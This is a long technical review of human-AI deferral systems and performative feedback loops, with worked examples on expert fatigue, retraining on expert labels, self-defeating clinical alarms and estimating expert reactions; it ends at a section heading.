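Suppose a radiologist reads her first 50 scans of the day with 95% accuracy and any further scans with 60%, because she tires. The machine is right on 90% of the 50 scans that arrive in the morning and on 65% of the 50 harder ones that arrive in the afternoon. A system that gives each scan to whichever of the two is currently more accurate sends the morning scans to her and the afternoon scans to the machine, for an overall accuracy of 80%. A system that plans ahead does the reverse and reaches 92.5%.

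But planning depends on identifying the correct cause of fatigue. If the radiologist tires at three o'clock however many scans she has read, a system that tracks only her workload will mispredict her performance. A system that tracks her results can detect the change, but only while it still sends her cases, so Mou and colleagues suggest occasional deferrals to check whether she has recovered.

### Practice and two stable policies

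Fatigue makes the expert worse as the deferral rate rises, and practice makes her better. Suppose that in the running example her settled error rate is

h(d) = max(0.05, 0.55 − 0.6d)

She errs on 5% of her cases if she handles at least 83% of the stream, on 25% if she handles half of it, and on 55% if she handles almost none. (On a yes-or-no question, 55% is worse than guessing, but levelling the curve off at 50% would change little below.)

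Refitting to 1 − 2h changes a deferral rate d to 1.2d − 0.1 (or to 0 if that is negative) when d is at most 83%, and to 90% when d is higher. Policies that defer 0%, 50% or 90% of cases reproduce themselves, but rates near 50% move away from it. Each retraining multiplies the rate's distance from 50% by 1.2 until it reaches 0% or 90%.

| Retraining | Rate, starting at 60% | Total error | Rate, starting at 40% | Total error |
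|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 15.4% | 40% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 13.7% | 35.6% | 22.3% |
| 4 | 70.7% | 11.0% | 29.3% | 23.5% |
| 6 | 79.9% | 6.7% | 20.1% | 24.6% |
| 8 | 90% | 4.75% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| 9 | 90% | 4.75% | 0% | 25% |

The same expert and machine end with an error of 4.75% or 25%, depending only on the designer's starting point. The policy at 90% is also the best possible one, because small changes in the load there do not affect her error rate.

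A pilot is now misleading in the opposite direction. An expert who has no practice and sees only a few cases a day during the pilot errs on 55% of them, so the formula gives a deferral rate of zero. If the designer measures her before the system goes live, while she still handles every case, she errs on 5%. The formula then gives a deferral rate of 90%, and the system's actual error rate matches the predicted 4.75%.

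A small sample of deferred cases can't reveal the better policy either. With the tiring expert, a small sample showed her at her best. Here, a designer who defers 5% of cases as a check finds that the expert errs on 52% of them, which seems to confirm that the machine should decide every case. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee for data that depend on past policies doesn't distinguish between the two outcomes, because on an unpractised expert's answers no fixed deferral rate does better than deferring nothing.

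A better machine raises the dividing line. If the machine's error probability runs from 0 to 0.4 instead of 0 to 0.5, the line rises from a deferral rate of 50% to 75%. An expert at a deferral rate of 60% would have climbed to 90% with the weaker machine, but now receives 52.5% of cases, then 41%, then 24%, then none. The total error ends at 20%, the machine's own error rate, whereas a deferral rate of 87.5% would have given 4.7%.

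Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, prove a similar result for a person who decides how much work to hand to an AI. Her skill grows when she does tasks herself and decays when she delegates them. If she always delegates the same share p, her skill settles at a single level, (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), where Δ is the strength of forgetting. With Δ = 2 and half of the tasks delegated, it settles at a third of full skill.

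If an expert delegates more whenever the AI outperforms her, she tends toward one of two outcomes. Either she keeps all of her skill and delegates nothing, or she loses it and delegates everything. The outcome depends on where she starts, and a more capable AI enlarges the range of starting points that lead to lost skill. In a deferral system, retraining, rather than the expert, adjusts the share of work delegated, but the feedback loop is the same. The model has no parameters fitted to data, so it shows that such a split can happen but not how often it does.

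Slow changes in skill make a temporary interruption risky. Suppose that each month the expert's error rate moves a fifth of the way towards h(d), and that she handles 90% of cases and errs on 5% of them. The company then lets the machine decide everything during a budget freeze, after which it measures her error rate and returns to monthly retraining. After a two-month freeze she errs on 23% of cases, just below the 25% threshold between recovery and the end of deferral. Retraining brings her back, but she needs more than four years to return to handling 83% of cases. After a three-month freeze she errs on 29%, and retraining ends deferral within four years. If the designer had instead ignored the logged errors and immediately given her 90% of cases again, her error rate would have fallen to 13% within five months.

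Direct evidence that experts lose skills they stop using is thin. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that measured such a loss. Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of those performed in the three months before their centres introduced software that points out polyps, and in 22.4% of those performed in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or season could explain part of the drop. The doctors also kept examining patients throughout, so the study shows how AI help may weaken a skill, whereas a deferral system withholds cases. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, reviews experiments on people who are still learning. In one, access to ordinary ChatGPT raised high-school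 students' practice grades in mathematics by 48% but lowered their grades by 17% on exams taken without it, while a version that gave hints avoided the loss. Other results suggest that AI help can improve skills. Call-centre workers, for example, still handled chats faster during outages of their AI assistant than before they had it. None of these studies compared experts' accuracy at several volumes of work, which a designer would need to draw the curve h(d) and find its dividing line.

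## Retraining on the experts' own decisions when the truth is unknown

So far, the designer's log has recorded whether the expert was right, but in many jobs nobody ever finds out. Checking a doctor's diagnosis, for example, would take a panel of specialists or months of follow-up. A company that trains a diagnostic model on patient records therefore has to treat the doctors' decisions as the truth, including those they made after seeing the previous model's suggestions.

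*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) studies this loop for systems that advise people. In each round the firm deploys a model, people see its suggested answer to each problem and submit their own, and the firm trains the next model to reproduce what people submitted. The firm also judges each model by how closely it matches people's answers, because it has no other answers to compare the model's with. The true answer to each problem never changes, so deploying a model affects only the quality of the labels.

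### The collaborative characteristic function

To describe the loop, Sühr and colleagues use a utility function U, which is highest for the true answer and falls as an answer moves away from it. The firm can't compute U, but a researcher who knows the truth can. The collaborative characteristic function maps the quality of a model M to the average quality of the decisions that people make with its help:

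Δ(U(M)) = U(M) + δ

Here δ is the quality that people add to the model's answers, and it is negative if they make them worse.

We can plot this function with the model's quality on the horizontal axis and the quality of people's decisions on the vertical axis. If training reproduces people's answers perfectly, the next model is exactly as good as the last round's decisions. A round of retraining then moves up from the model's quality to the curve, and sideways to the 45-degree line, where the two qualities are equal. Each model is better than the one before where the curve lies above the line, and worse where it lies below. Stable points lie where the curve meets the line, because people there neither improve nor damage the model's answers.

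Two propositions cover the simplest cases. The first says that if people do at least as well as the model alone for every possible model, quality never falls from one round to the next, and retraining eventually reaches a stable point. Quality can't fall because each model is as good as the decisions it was trained on, and people then match or improve on it. Retraining must reach a stable point because quality has a maximum and, by assumption, each increase has a minimum size. If that minimum is a tenth of a percentage point, quality that starts at 72% can increase at most 280 times. The second proposition says that if people never do better than the model alone, quality never rises, and retraining ends at a stable point no better than the start. Neither proposition guarantees that decisions at the stable point match the truth.

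A real curve may cross the line more than once, so it can have several stable points. Some of them are like the 50% deferral rate of the expert who improves with practice, in that retraining improves a model that starts slightly above the stable point and worsens one that starts slightly below it. If a better model made people so careless that their decisions got worse, the curve would slope downwards. If the slope were steep enough, retraining would overshoot the stable point and cycle.

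### Why agreement doesn't reveal quality

A firm that reaches a stable point doesn't know how good that point is. Suppose two hospitals start with the same model, which is right on 75% of yes-or-no diagnoses. Doctors at the first hospital check its suggestions carefully, correcting 45% of the wrong ones and wrongly changing 5% of the right ones. Doctors at the second mostly accept its suggestions, correcting 11.25% of the wrong ones and wrongly changing 7.5% of the right ones. Both hospitals retrain their models every year on their doctors' decisions.

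| Year | Careful hospital: model's accuracy | Doctors agree with model | Accepting hospital: model's accuracy | Doctors agree with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 85% | 75% | 91.6% |
| 2 | 82.5% | 88% | 72.2% | 91.5% |
| 3 | 86.3% | 89.5% | 69.9% | 91.4% |
| 4 | 88.1% | 90.3% | 68.0% | 91.3% |
| Long run | 90% | 91% | 60% | 91% |

If doctors correct a share c of the model's wrong answers and change a share s of its right answers to wrong ones, repeated retraining on their decisions makes accuracy settle at c/(c + s), whatever the accuracy of the first model. The two hospitals end up with the same rate of agreement between doctors and model, but their accuracy differs by 30 percentage points. In the first four years, agreement is higher at the hospital whose diagnoses are getting worse.

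The shares c and s vary between people. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. Reviewers with a more negative attitude to AI changed more of the labels. They wrongly changed more correct labels, but they also left fewer errors uncorrected and were more accurate overall. The point where retraining settles could therefore depend on which reviewers a firm hires.

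### The knapsack experiment

Sühr and colleagues measured part of a characteristic function on a task with a known best answer. In their knapsack problems, a person chooses which of 18 items to pack to get the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. The researchers made the problems hard by giving heavier items higher values. They scored each solution as a percentage of the best achievable value. Filling the knapsack at random earns about 60%.

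The study recruited 1,408 people in the United Kingdom and excluded 119 for reloading pages or using the back button, leaving 1,289. Each participant worked on ten problems, with three minutes for each. Some worked alone, while others saw a solution from one of six models, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92%.

People who saw the weakest model's solutions scored 89.4%, those who saw the best model's scored 92.6%, and comparable people without advice scored 90.9%. The weakest model's advice therefore seems to have lowered scores by about 1.5 points. That raw difference could be chance (p = 0.147), but after adjustment for time spent on each problem it is 1.3 points and statistically significant. People still scored 17.5 points higher than the weakest model did alone. This advantage shrank as the models got better, and over the best model it was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from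 zero.

The measured curve lies above the 45-degree line until the two meet at about 92%, which Sühr and colleagues take as the stable point. The curve is nearly flat, so retraining would reach that point quickly. If the curve were a straight line between its two ends, a firm that started with the 72% model would have an 89.4% model after one retraining, a 92.2% model after two and a 92.6% model after three. The gain over people working without any model would be less than two percentage points.

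Many participants submitted solutions worth less than the one the model suggested, although the screen displayed the value of both. If everyone had submitted the better of the two, the whole curve and its stable point would have been higher. People followed the advice more often as the models improved, but when they departed from a good model's solution, they usually submitted a worse one.

#### Bonuses

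The experiment also tested the idea behind the effort models, that an expert works harder if a correct answer pays her more. Everyone who averaged at least 70% earned £2 in base pay. Among people working without advice, one group earned nothing more, and the others earned 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above 70. At 90%, the largest bonus was worth £4, twice the base pay. The group without a bonus scored 89.7% and the others scored between 88.6% and 90%, but the differences were not statistically significant. A quiz that made sure people understood the bonus changed the result by 0.9 points, which was also not significant.

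The data don't rule out an effect of about one point, and people who already reach 90% of the optimum in three minutes may have little to gain from trying harder. The researchers paid everyone above the minimum wage, and they did not vary the bonus for people who had advice. But *Bias in the Loop* also found that extra pay for the top performers made no meaningful difference when people had suggestions to review. A designer who plans to pay experts for more effort should first test whether money changes their answers.

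#### How far the curve can be trusted

Sühr and colleagues trained all six models on optimal solutions before the experiment instead of retraining them on the participants' answers, because running the rounds one after another would have cost too much. Afterwards they trained models on the participants' solutions and found that the quality of these models covered a wide range that includes the original six. The quality levels in the experiment are therefore realistic, but a model that learns from people also learns their typical mistakes, which people may find harder to spot. If so, the true curve would lie lower.

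The stable point is at the best model tested, so people might still have improved on a slightly better one. It also depends on the measure. If the score is the share of problems solved optimally, which was about 20% for people alone, people improved on all six models and the curve did not meet the line.

The assumption of perfect training matters too, because imperfect training in effect tilts the 45-degree line, as Sühr and colleagues note. The line tilts upwards if the new model is worse than the decisions it learned from and downwards if it is better. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment in which a neural network was slightly more accurate than the people whose answers it was trained on, but much more biased. Fifty people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression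 was more happy or more sad. They were right 63% of the time and chose "more sad" for 53% of the sets, when the correct share was half. The network was right 66% of the time but chose "more sad" for 65% of the sets.

### When only the deferred cases have expert labels

In the knapsack experiment a person decided every case, whereas in a deferral system the expert decides only the deferred cases and may not see the machine's answer. The policy still influences her decisions through the number and mix of cases she receives, so the quality of the resulting labels still depends on the deployed system. But the designer can no longer use those labels to choose the deferral rate.

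If the expert's decision is the label, she is right by definition on every case she receives. In the running example, her logged error rate is h = 0, so the formula 1 − 2h gives a deferral rate of 100%. When she is wrong and the machine is right, her mistake counts as the machine's error, so even on its easiest cases, where it is never wrong, the machine appears to err as often as she actually does. With the tiring expert (k = 0.25), deferring everything produces 35% errors, against 25% for the machine alone. The next log again records no errors by the expert, so retraining returns the same policy.

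A designer can avoid scoring an expert against her own decisions by asking several experts about the same case. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) trains both the classifier and the deferral rule on the experts' combined decision, rewarding experts who match it and penalising those who don't. If most of the experts share a mistake, this procedure penalises the ones who are right. To address this, the paper proposes starting training from a prior belief about which experts suit which cases, so the result depends on how good that belief is.

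A separate problem is that the log holds no expert decisions for the cases the machine handled. One could train the next classifier on the deferred cases alone, but *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that such a model must extrapolate to the unlabelled cases and may be wrong there. It adds that the usual deferral methods don't help, because nobody can assess human or machine accuracy on those cases.

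The other option is to fill the gaps with the machine's own answers. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) models a similar procedure, in which every round adds some examples labelled by people and some labelled by the current model. In its experiments, retraining on the growing collection raised accuracy but increased bias. The human-labelled examples in that model are a random sample, and people label them the same way in every round. A deferral log guarantees neither condition, because the policy sends the expert the hard cases and may change how the expert answers them.

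#### Random and systematic mistakes

The harm from bad labels depends on whether the mistakes are random or systematic. Suppose a tired expert errs at random on 30% of yes-or-no cases. The correct answer is still the more common label for every type of case, so a classifier with enough data can learn it. But a classifier trained on systematic mistakes learns wrong answers. The participants in the galaxy experiment, for example, answered as if the classes were evenly split, and the clinicians who saw a deferral message undertreated. A classifier trained on their decisions would learn the same tendencies.

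Random and systematic mistakes are worse together. Glickman and Sharot trained their network on correct labels after switching 3% of them towards "more sad", and it reproduced a bias of 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same 3-point bias, it called every set of faces sad. With nothing else to learn from, the network could improve its predictions only by exploiting the bias. If a deferral policy both tires the expert and gives her a lopsided mix of cases, the workload makes her labels noisier and the mix biases them.

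### When an alarm prevents what it predicts

Sometimes the designer observes the outcome, but only after the expert's decision has changed it. For the nurse who flagged patients overnight, successful treatment made half of her correct flags look like false alarms. Scoring her against her own decisions would count every flag as correct, so neither method would measure her real accuracy.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) calls the resulting error in a retrained model performative bias. The paper studies a system that raises an alarm when the predicted risk is high, so that someone will act to reduce it. The better the action works, the safer the patients look in the new data, so a model retrained on those data underestimates the risk. In the paper's simulation, the first alarm system cut the share of bad outcomes from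 about 50% to about 3%. Naive retraining would have raised it by 47 percentage points, undoing the whole gain.

A hypothetical hospital sees 1,000 patients a year with a certain test result. Of those left untreated, 60% deteriorate, compared with 30% of those treated. Without an alarm, doctors treat 20% of these patients, so 540 deteriorate. A model trained on those records estimates a 54% risk, which is above the alarm threshold of 50%. With the alarm on, doctors treat 90% and only 330 deteriorate. The next model, trained on that year's records, estimates a 33% risk and raises no alarm, so doctors go back to treating 20% and 540 patients deteriorate again. The model after that estimates 54%, and the cycle repeats.

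The correction needs to separate the effect of treatment from the effect of the alarm. Boeken and colleagues look for what they call a domain pivot, a set of recorded variables that, once known, makes the outcome independent of whether the system is running. If the alarm affects patients only by changing their treatment, the patient's features and the treatment form such a set. The calculation then has two steps:

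1. Using the records made under the alarm, estimate the risk for each combination of features and treatment. Here it is 30% with treatment and 60% without.
2. Average these risks over the treatments that doctors would choose without the alarm. Here that gives 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 60% = 54%.

The corrected model keeps the alarm on. The hospital can find out what doctors would do without the alarm by asking them to record their intended treatment before they see the prediction, so it doesn't need to switch the alarm off. It can also check a retrained model before deployment by showing the model's prediction to one doctor, who states a treatment plan, while a colleague who hasn't seen the prediction treats the patient. In the simulation, this check would have revealed the 47-point harm.

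The method fails if doctors act on information that the records lack. Suppose the 100 patients whom doctors left untreated despite the alarm were the ones who looked healthiest, and only 40% of them deteriorated. The same calculation now gives about 38%, and the model stops raising the alarm although the risk is unchanged. Boeken and colleagues therefore assume that the hospital records everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome, and they concede that this assumption is restrictive.

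The procedure also fails if doctors treat everyone the alarm flags, since step 1 then has no untreated high-risk patients to learn from. In the simulation Boeken and colleagues specify, the alarm triggers action in every high-risk case, so their estimate for untreated high-risk patients must come from extrapolating a curve fitted to low-risk patients. Their extension for missing labels has the same weakness in deferral. If a rejector always keeps a certain kind of case for the machine, there are no expert decisions on that kind, and averaging cannot replace them.

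#### Scores that settle or swing

Many hospitals show doctors a risk score instead of an on/off alarm and let them respond in proportion. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse repeated retraining of such a score. They assume that a higher score leads to more intervention and that intervention lowers the risk, so each new score is a decreasing function of the last one. Retraining leaves exactly one score unchanged. If the function's slope there is −1 or steeper, the scores end up alternating between two values unless they start at that point.

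Suppose patients have a 60% risk of an emergency admission without extra care, and the care removes a share of that risk equal to the score. Retraining gives successive scores of 60%, 24%, 45.6% and 32.6%, which approach 37.5%. A score of 37.5% prompts just enough care to bring the risk down to 37.5%, so it looks perfectly accurate, but a doctor who reads it as the risk without extra care underestimates that risk by 22.5 points. If doctors react twice as strongly, the score alternates between 60% and zero. Liley and colleagues consider neither outcome desirable. They also show that a better fitting method can perform worse in use, which might lead a hospital to reject a good update.

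This problem arose in Scotland, where the health service has given family doctors a score for each patient's risk of emergency admission since 2012. Developers built a successor from the records of about 5.8 million residents, but doctors had already been acting on the old score. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that the new score might therefore rate some patients too low and draw care away from them. The developers couldn't measure this bias because they had no records of the same doctors working without the old score. They proposed showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which makes underestimates less likely but slightly reduces overall accuracy.

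Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes a simulation on 130,000 critical care admissions at two American institutions, in which retraining a model after use could degrade it further. Other models could degrade too, because preventing sepsis also prevents some deaths, which distorts the data for a model that predicts death.

A drop in accuracy is therefore ambiguous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines models that stay accurate because acting on them causes the predicted harm, as when doctors withhold treatment from patients predicted to die. It finds that a loss of discrimination, the ability to rank patients by risk, may instead indicate that using the model is helping patients.

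### Several rounds with real people

No published study appears to have retrained a deferral system on real people's decisions over several rounds, or to have followed an advice system through enough rounds to see where it settles.

The closest study to this setting is *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021). Students labelled posts with the help of suggested labels, and for one group the researchers updated the model that made the suggestions as the students worked. On average, these students accepted as many suggestions as those whose model stayed fixed, though individuals differed widely. The study checked whether the updated model amplified its own biases, but it had only two rounds of annotation, and a person labelled every post.

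Glickman and Sharot tested one round of the loop by showing the biased network's answers to new participants. Before seeing any of those answers, the participants called 49.9% of the sets "more sad". In the last block of trials with the network, they called 61% "more sad", even though they answered each set before seeing the network's answer to it. When the advice came from people instead, the bias did not grow. Glickman and Sharot did not report training a second network on the new participants' answers, which would have shown whether the bias keeps growing or levels off.

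Other experiments run for several rounds and leave the machine unchanged. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), an AI introduced a strategy, and successive generations of people then learned it from one another. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people played five rounds of a game against an AI that made the same prediction about them every time.

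*Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) observes that studies of feedback loops mostly use existing data to check theoretical models. It calls for data that record the recommendations, people's reactions and the retraining at every round. Sühr and colleagues considered collecting such data by training each knapsack model on the answers people gave when using the previous model. They decided against it because repeating the study for every model would have added cost and chances for error.

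## Estimating the expert's reaction and designing for it

A designer can reach a stable policy through repeated retraining without knowing how the expert reacts. The optimal policy depends on that reaction, however, so finding it requires estimating the response map, and ordinary deferral logs rarely contain the data needed to do this.

### What one policy's log can identify

Suppose a system has deferred 40% of cases for a year, and the expert has erred on 20% of them. In the running example, three different experts could have produced this log:

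| Expert | Error rate at deferral rate d | Best deferral rate | Total error there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2 | 60% | 16% |
| Tires with load | 0.1 + 0.25d | 40% | 17% |
| Improves with practice | 0.3 − 0.25d | 100% | 5% |

Another year at the same rate would measure the 20% more precisely, but it wouldn't help the designer choose between the three.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) models a system that turns the features x of a case into a prediction ŷ, where the outcome depends on both: y = g(x, ŷ) + noise. The designer wants to know what the outcome would have been for the same x with a different ŷ. The paper proves that if the deployed system is deterministic, no amount of data can separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of x, because each x comes with only one ŷ. Messages to experts raise the same problem.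 If a system attaches a deferral note to every blurred X-ray and to no clear one, the radiologist's low accuracy on the images with notes may come from the blur or from the note.

They give three conditions under which the log does identify the effect. The most general is randomness, where the system sometimes gives different predictions for the same x. The designer can then compare the outcomes and forecast the effect of any new system whose predictions for each x had some chance of occurring under the old one.

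The second condition is that the deployed model is more complex than the direct effect of x. Suppose the outcome is αx + βŷ and the system predicts ŷ = γx² + ξx. Any curvature in the outcome must then come from the predictions, so the designer can work out β from its size. If γ = 0, there is no curvature, and many pairs of α and β fit the log equally well. The method works only if the direct effect is linear, which the designer cannot confirm from the log.

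The third condition is that the predictions take discrete values, such as "approve" and "reject", while the direct effect of x on the outcome is smooth and adds to the effect of the prediction. The jump in the outcome where the prediction switches then measures the prediction's effect.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on census income records with simulated reactions to predictions. When none of the conditions held, a model that used the old predictions as an input forecast outcomes under a new system less accurately than a model that ignored them. When any one held, the first model did as well as a model trained on the new system's own data. A little random noise in the predictions was enough to achieve this. The approach requires the company to record the predictions people saw, which public datasets seldom include.

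A deferral threshold creates a jump of the third kind, because cases with scores just above it go to the expert and nearly identical ones just below it stay with the machine. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* compares accuracy on either side of the threshold to estimate the gain from deferral there. It treats the expert as fixed and leaves the effect of deferral on human behaviour to future work. With the tiring expert, this estimate is zero at the stable deferral rate and positive at the optimal one, so a designer who acted on it would defer too many cases.

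### Varying the workload

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. This assumption fails when an expert reacts to her workload, so their conditions cover messages better than workloads. To learn how strongly she reacts to her workload, the designer has to change the deferral rate itself.

If the expert's error rate is linear in the deferral rate, measuring it at two deferral rates is enough to estimate the line. Suppose she errs on 20% of cases at a deferral rate of 40%, and on 30% at a rate of 80%. The slope is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.4) = 0.25 and the intercept is 0.1, so her error rate at deferral rate d is h(d) = 0.1 + 0.25d. For any line h(d) = a + kd, the optimal deferral rate is (1 − 2a)/(1 + 4k), as long as this lies between 0 and 1 and k is above −0.25. In this example, the optimal rate is 0.8/2 = 40%.

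The two deferral rates should be far apart. With 1,000 deferred cases at each of 40% and 80%, the standard error of the slope is about 0.05. Comparing 40% with 50% raises it to about 0.18, which is too large to distinguish an expert who tires from one whose accuracy is fixed. Both figures assume that the cases are independent, but cases read on the same day share that day's conditions. If her accuracy also varies from day to day, the designer needs many days at each rate, however many cases she reads in a day.

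A company would normally compare two policies by assigning cases to them at random during the same week. If one expert handles both groups, this test can favor the wrong policy. Suppose the designer uses a deferral rate of 45% for half of the cases and 55% for the other half. The expert receives 50% of all cases and errs on 22.5% of those from each group. The total error is 17.7% in the 45% group and 17.4% in the 55% group, so deferring more looks better. But if the designer used each rate for all cases, the total error would be 17.1% at 45% and 18.1% at 55%. The test misses this increase because the additional work raises the expert's error rate equally in both groups.

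The designer can avoid this by giving the two rates to separate groups of experts, or by alternating them, with each period long enough for the expert's behavior to settle. Alternating is safer than switching once, because a new staff rota or type of fraud might arrive at the same time as a single switch.

Retraining provides some of this variation. The designer who started from the pilot and refitted the system after each round has already deployed rates of 80%, 40%, 60% and 50%, and the expert's error rates at those loads were 30%, 20%, 25% and 22.5%. If the company kept a separate log for each round, the designer can draw the line through these points without a new experiment. Later rounds add less information, because the rate hardly changes once the policy is nearly stable.

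### Optimising through a model that may be wrong

A linear model of the expert's reaction is a guess, and *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) studies what happens when such a guess is wrong. In its procedure, the designer deploys a range of policies and records the data that each produces, fits a simple model of the reaction to these data, and then finds, by computation alone, the policy with the lowest performative risk under the fitted model.

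One of their examples is a coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast θ. The true chance is 0.5 + μθ + ηθ², but the forecaster assumes 0.5 + βθ and fits β to the outcomes of forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1. With enough data, β approaches μ + 0.75η. When μ and η are both 0.1, the fitted model recommends a forecast of 63.5%, and the best forecast is 63.4%, so leaving out the ηθ² term does almost no harm.

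Their theorem limits the harm in general. Let e be the largest difference, over all policies, between a policy's true performative risk and the risk the fitted model assigns to it. The chosen policy's true risk is at most e above its modelled risk. Its modelled risk is no higher than that of the truly optimal policy, because the designer chose the policy with the lowest modelled risk. The optimal policy's modelled risk is at most e above its true risk. The chosen policy's true risk is therefore at most 2e above the optimum.

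Part of e comes from the limited data, and for many models it shrinks like 1/√n as the number of observations n grows. The rest arises because the model has the wrong form, and more data can't remove it. Lin and Zrnic compare fitting a model with using bandit algorithms, which try out policies without assuming any form for the reaction. The error of one such algorithm shrinks like n^(−1/(p+1)) for a policy with p parameters. With ten parameters, halving that error takes about 2,000 times as much data, whereas halving the part of e that comes from limited data takes four times as much if it shrinks like 1/√n.

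The next table shows the results of this procedure for three of the experts from earlier sections. For each expert, the designer observes the error rate at deferral rates of 40% and 80%, draws a straight line through the two points, and deploys the deferral rate that would be best if the expert's error followed that line.

| Expert | Error rates seen at 40% and 80% | Rate chosen | Total error | Lowest possible | Full retraining from the pilot |
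|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tires steadily (k = 0.25) | 20%, 30% | 40% | 17.0% | 17.0% | 17.9% |
| Has a fixed total effort | 10%, 25% | 44% | 12.2% | 11.25% | 16.1% |
| Has a breaking point at 50% | 10%, 40% | 35% | 14.1% | 11.25% | 25.5% |

The line is wrong for the last two experts and gives them negative error rates at low loads. It still beats full retraining for both, because it reflects that a heavy load makes them worse. For the expert with a fixed total effort, the total error the line predicts is always within 2.5 points of the true total, so by the theorem the loss is at most 5 points, and the actual loss is 1 point.

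The same linear model can mislead a designer who observes the wrong loads. The expert with the breaking point errs on 10% of her cases at deferral rates of both 20% and 40%. A line through these two points is flat, so a designer who relies on it would choose the fixed-expert rate of 80%, where the total error is 33%. A model of the reaction is more reliable between the loads that the designer has tried than beyond them.

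Agarwal and colleagues cite a case at the US Air Force Academy in which researchers assigned cadets to squadrons in a way that earlier data suggested would raise performance. The plan failed because the cadets formed new peer groups that were not in the data. A designer can check for such surprises by comparing the predicted error with the actual error after deployment. For the expert with the breaking point, the straight line predicted an error of 12.8% at a deferral rate of 35%, but the actual error was 14.1%. The designer can add this third point to her curve and has reason to stop using the straight line.

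Lin and Zrnic warn that a coarse model may misrepresent some groups of people. They also assume that data respond immediately to each policy, so their procedure suits an expert with a long memory only if each trial lasts until her behavior has settled.

### An expert who reacts and also drifts

Most experts change for several reasons at once. Mou and colleagues modelled an expert who changes for outside reasons only, and the original theory of performative prediction covers only changes that the model causes. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two by writing the data in round t as a mixture:

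Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) · D(θ) + αₜ · Pₜ

Here D(θ) is the usual response to the deployed model θ, Pₜ is a distribution that changes over time for outside reasons, and αₜ is the share of the data that comes from Pₜ. When αₜ = 0, this is the original framework.

The stable model now moves from round to round, so retraining can only follow it. In each round, retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − αₜ)εβ/γ, which is the earlier factor scaled by 1 − αₜ, where αₜ is the share of the data that doesn't react. This share weakens the feedback loop, but it also moves the stable model.

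Full retraining diverged for a team of reviewers who react with k = 0.6. If a quarter of them are replaced with reviewers whose error rate is 10% at any load, the team's error rate becomes 0.1 + 0.45d, and retraining converges to a deferral rate of 42.1%. Convergence is slow because each round removes only a tenth of the remaining distance to that rate. If a new type of case then raises these reviewers' error rate to 14%, the stable deferral rate falls to 41.1%, and retraining starts moving towards it.

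Lee and Zrnic prove that the total loss of retraining, relative to the moving stable models, is at most proportional to the initial distance plus the distance that the stable model travels over time. Using records of 30,000 people, they also simulated credit applicants who adjust some of their features in response to the model. When the outside part of the data changed at random every round, retraining did better the faster that part faded. When the outside part stayed constant, retraining did better the larger it was.

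To follow the moving optimum instead, they propose deploying two slightly different policies at the same time, each to half of the population. The designer compares the two total errors and moves towards the better policy. Outside changes affect both halves, so the designer won't mistake them for a reaction to the policy. In the running example, one group of analysts could work at a deferral rate of 45% while a similar group worked at 55%. Their total errors would be 17.1% and 18.1%, so the designer should defer less. The two groups must not share a workload, for the same reason that spoiled the one-expert test.

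The method's guarantee requires the performative risk to be convex, and its bound on total loss grows with the number of parameters. A deferral rate is a single parameter, so the method suits it well. A neural network with thousands of parameters would need far more trials.

### Learning from logged interactions without a model of the person

In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) avoid specifying how people react. They call people impressionable if their answers depend on how the system presents its advice. For each case, the designer chooses whether to defer, what signal to show the person (such as a confidence score or a warning), and how to combine the person's answer with the machine's. The loss is the error of the final answer plus a penalty c for every case that goes to a person.

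Their algorithm learns an outcome model from logged interactions. The model takes a case and an action, which is their term for a combination of the three choices, and estimates the probabilities of each final answer and each correct label. The designer then supplies a cost c, computes the expected loss of every action and picks the action with the lowest loss. If c changes, the designer repeats this calculation without retraining the model.

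The outcome model need not be right about every case. For each policy under comparison, and for the policy that the designer derives from the model, its average predicted loss must come within a tolerance ε of the true average loss. An auditing step searches fresh logged data for a policy and a loss that violate this condition, and the algorithm corrects the model until the audit finds none. The guarantee is that, for every cost and loss under consideration, the resulting policy's loss is at most

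2ε + (log |A|)/τ

above that of the best policy in the comparison class. |A| is the number of possible actions, and τ measures how strongly the policy favours the action with the lowest predicted loss. If the policy always takes that action, the second term is zero.

The guarantee depends on coverage, meaning that the logging policy took every action in every kind of case with probability at least γ. To estimate the loss of an undeployed policy, the audit uses the logged interactions in which the system happened to take the action that policy would have taken, and weights each by the inverse of that action's probability under the logging policy. An interaction whose action had a 1% chance gets a weight of 100, so a few unusual answers can dominate the estimate. Gao and colleagues prove that an amount of data growing with 1/γ² is sufficient. Most deferral systems lack coverage, because a fixed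 threshold never sends the easy cases to the expert.

#### Three experiments

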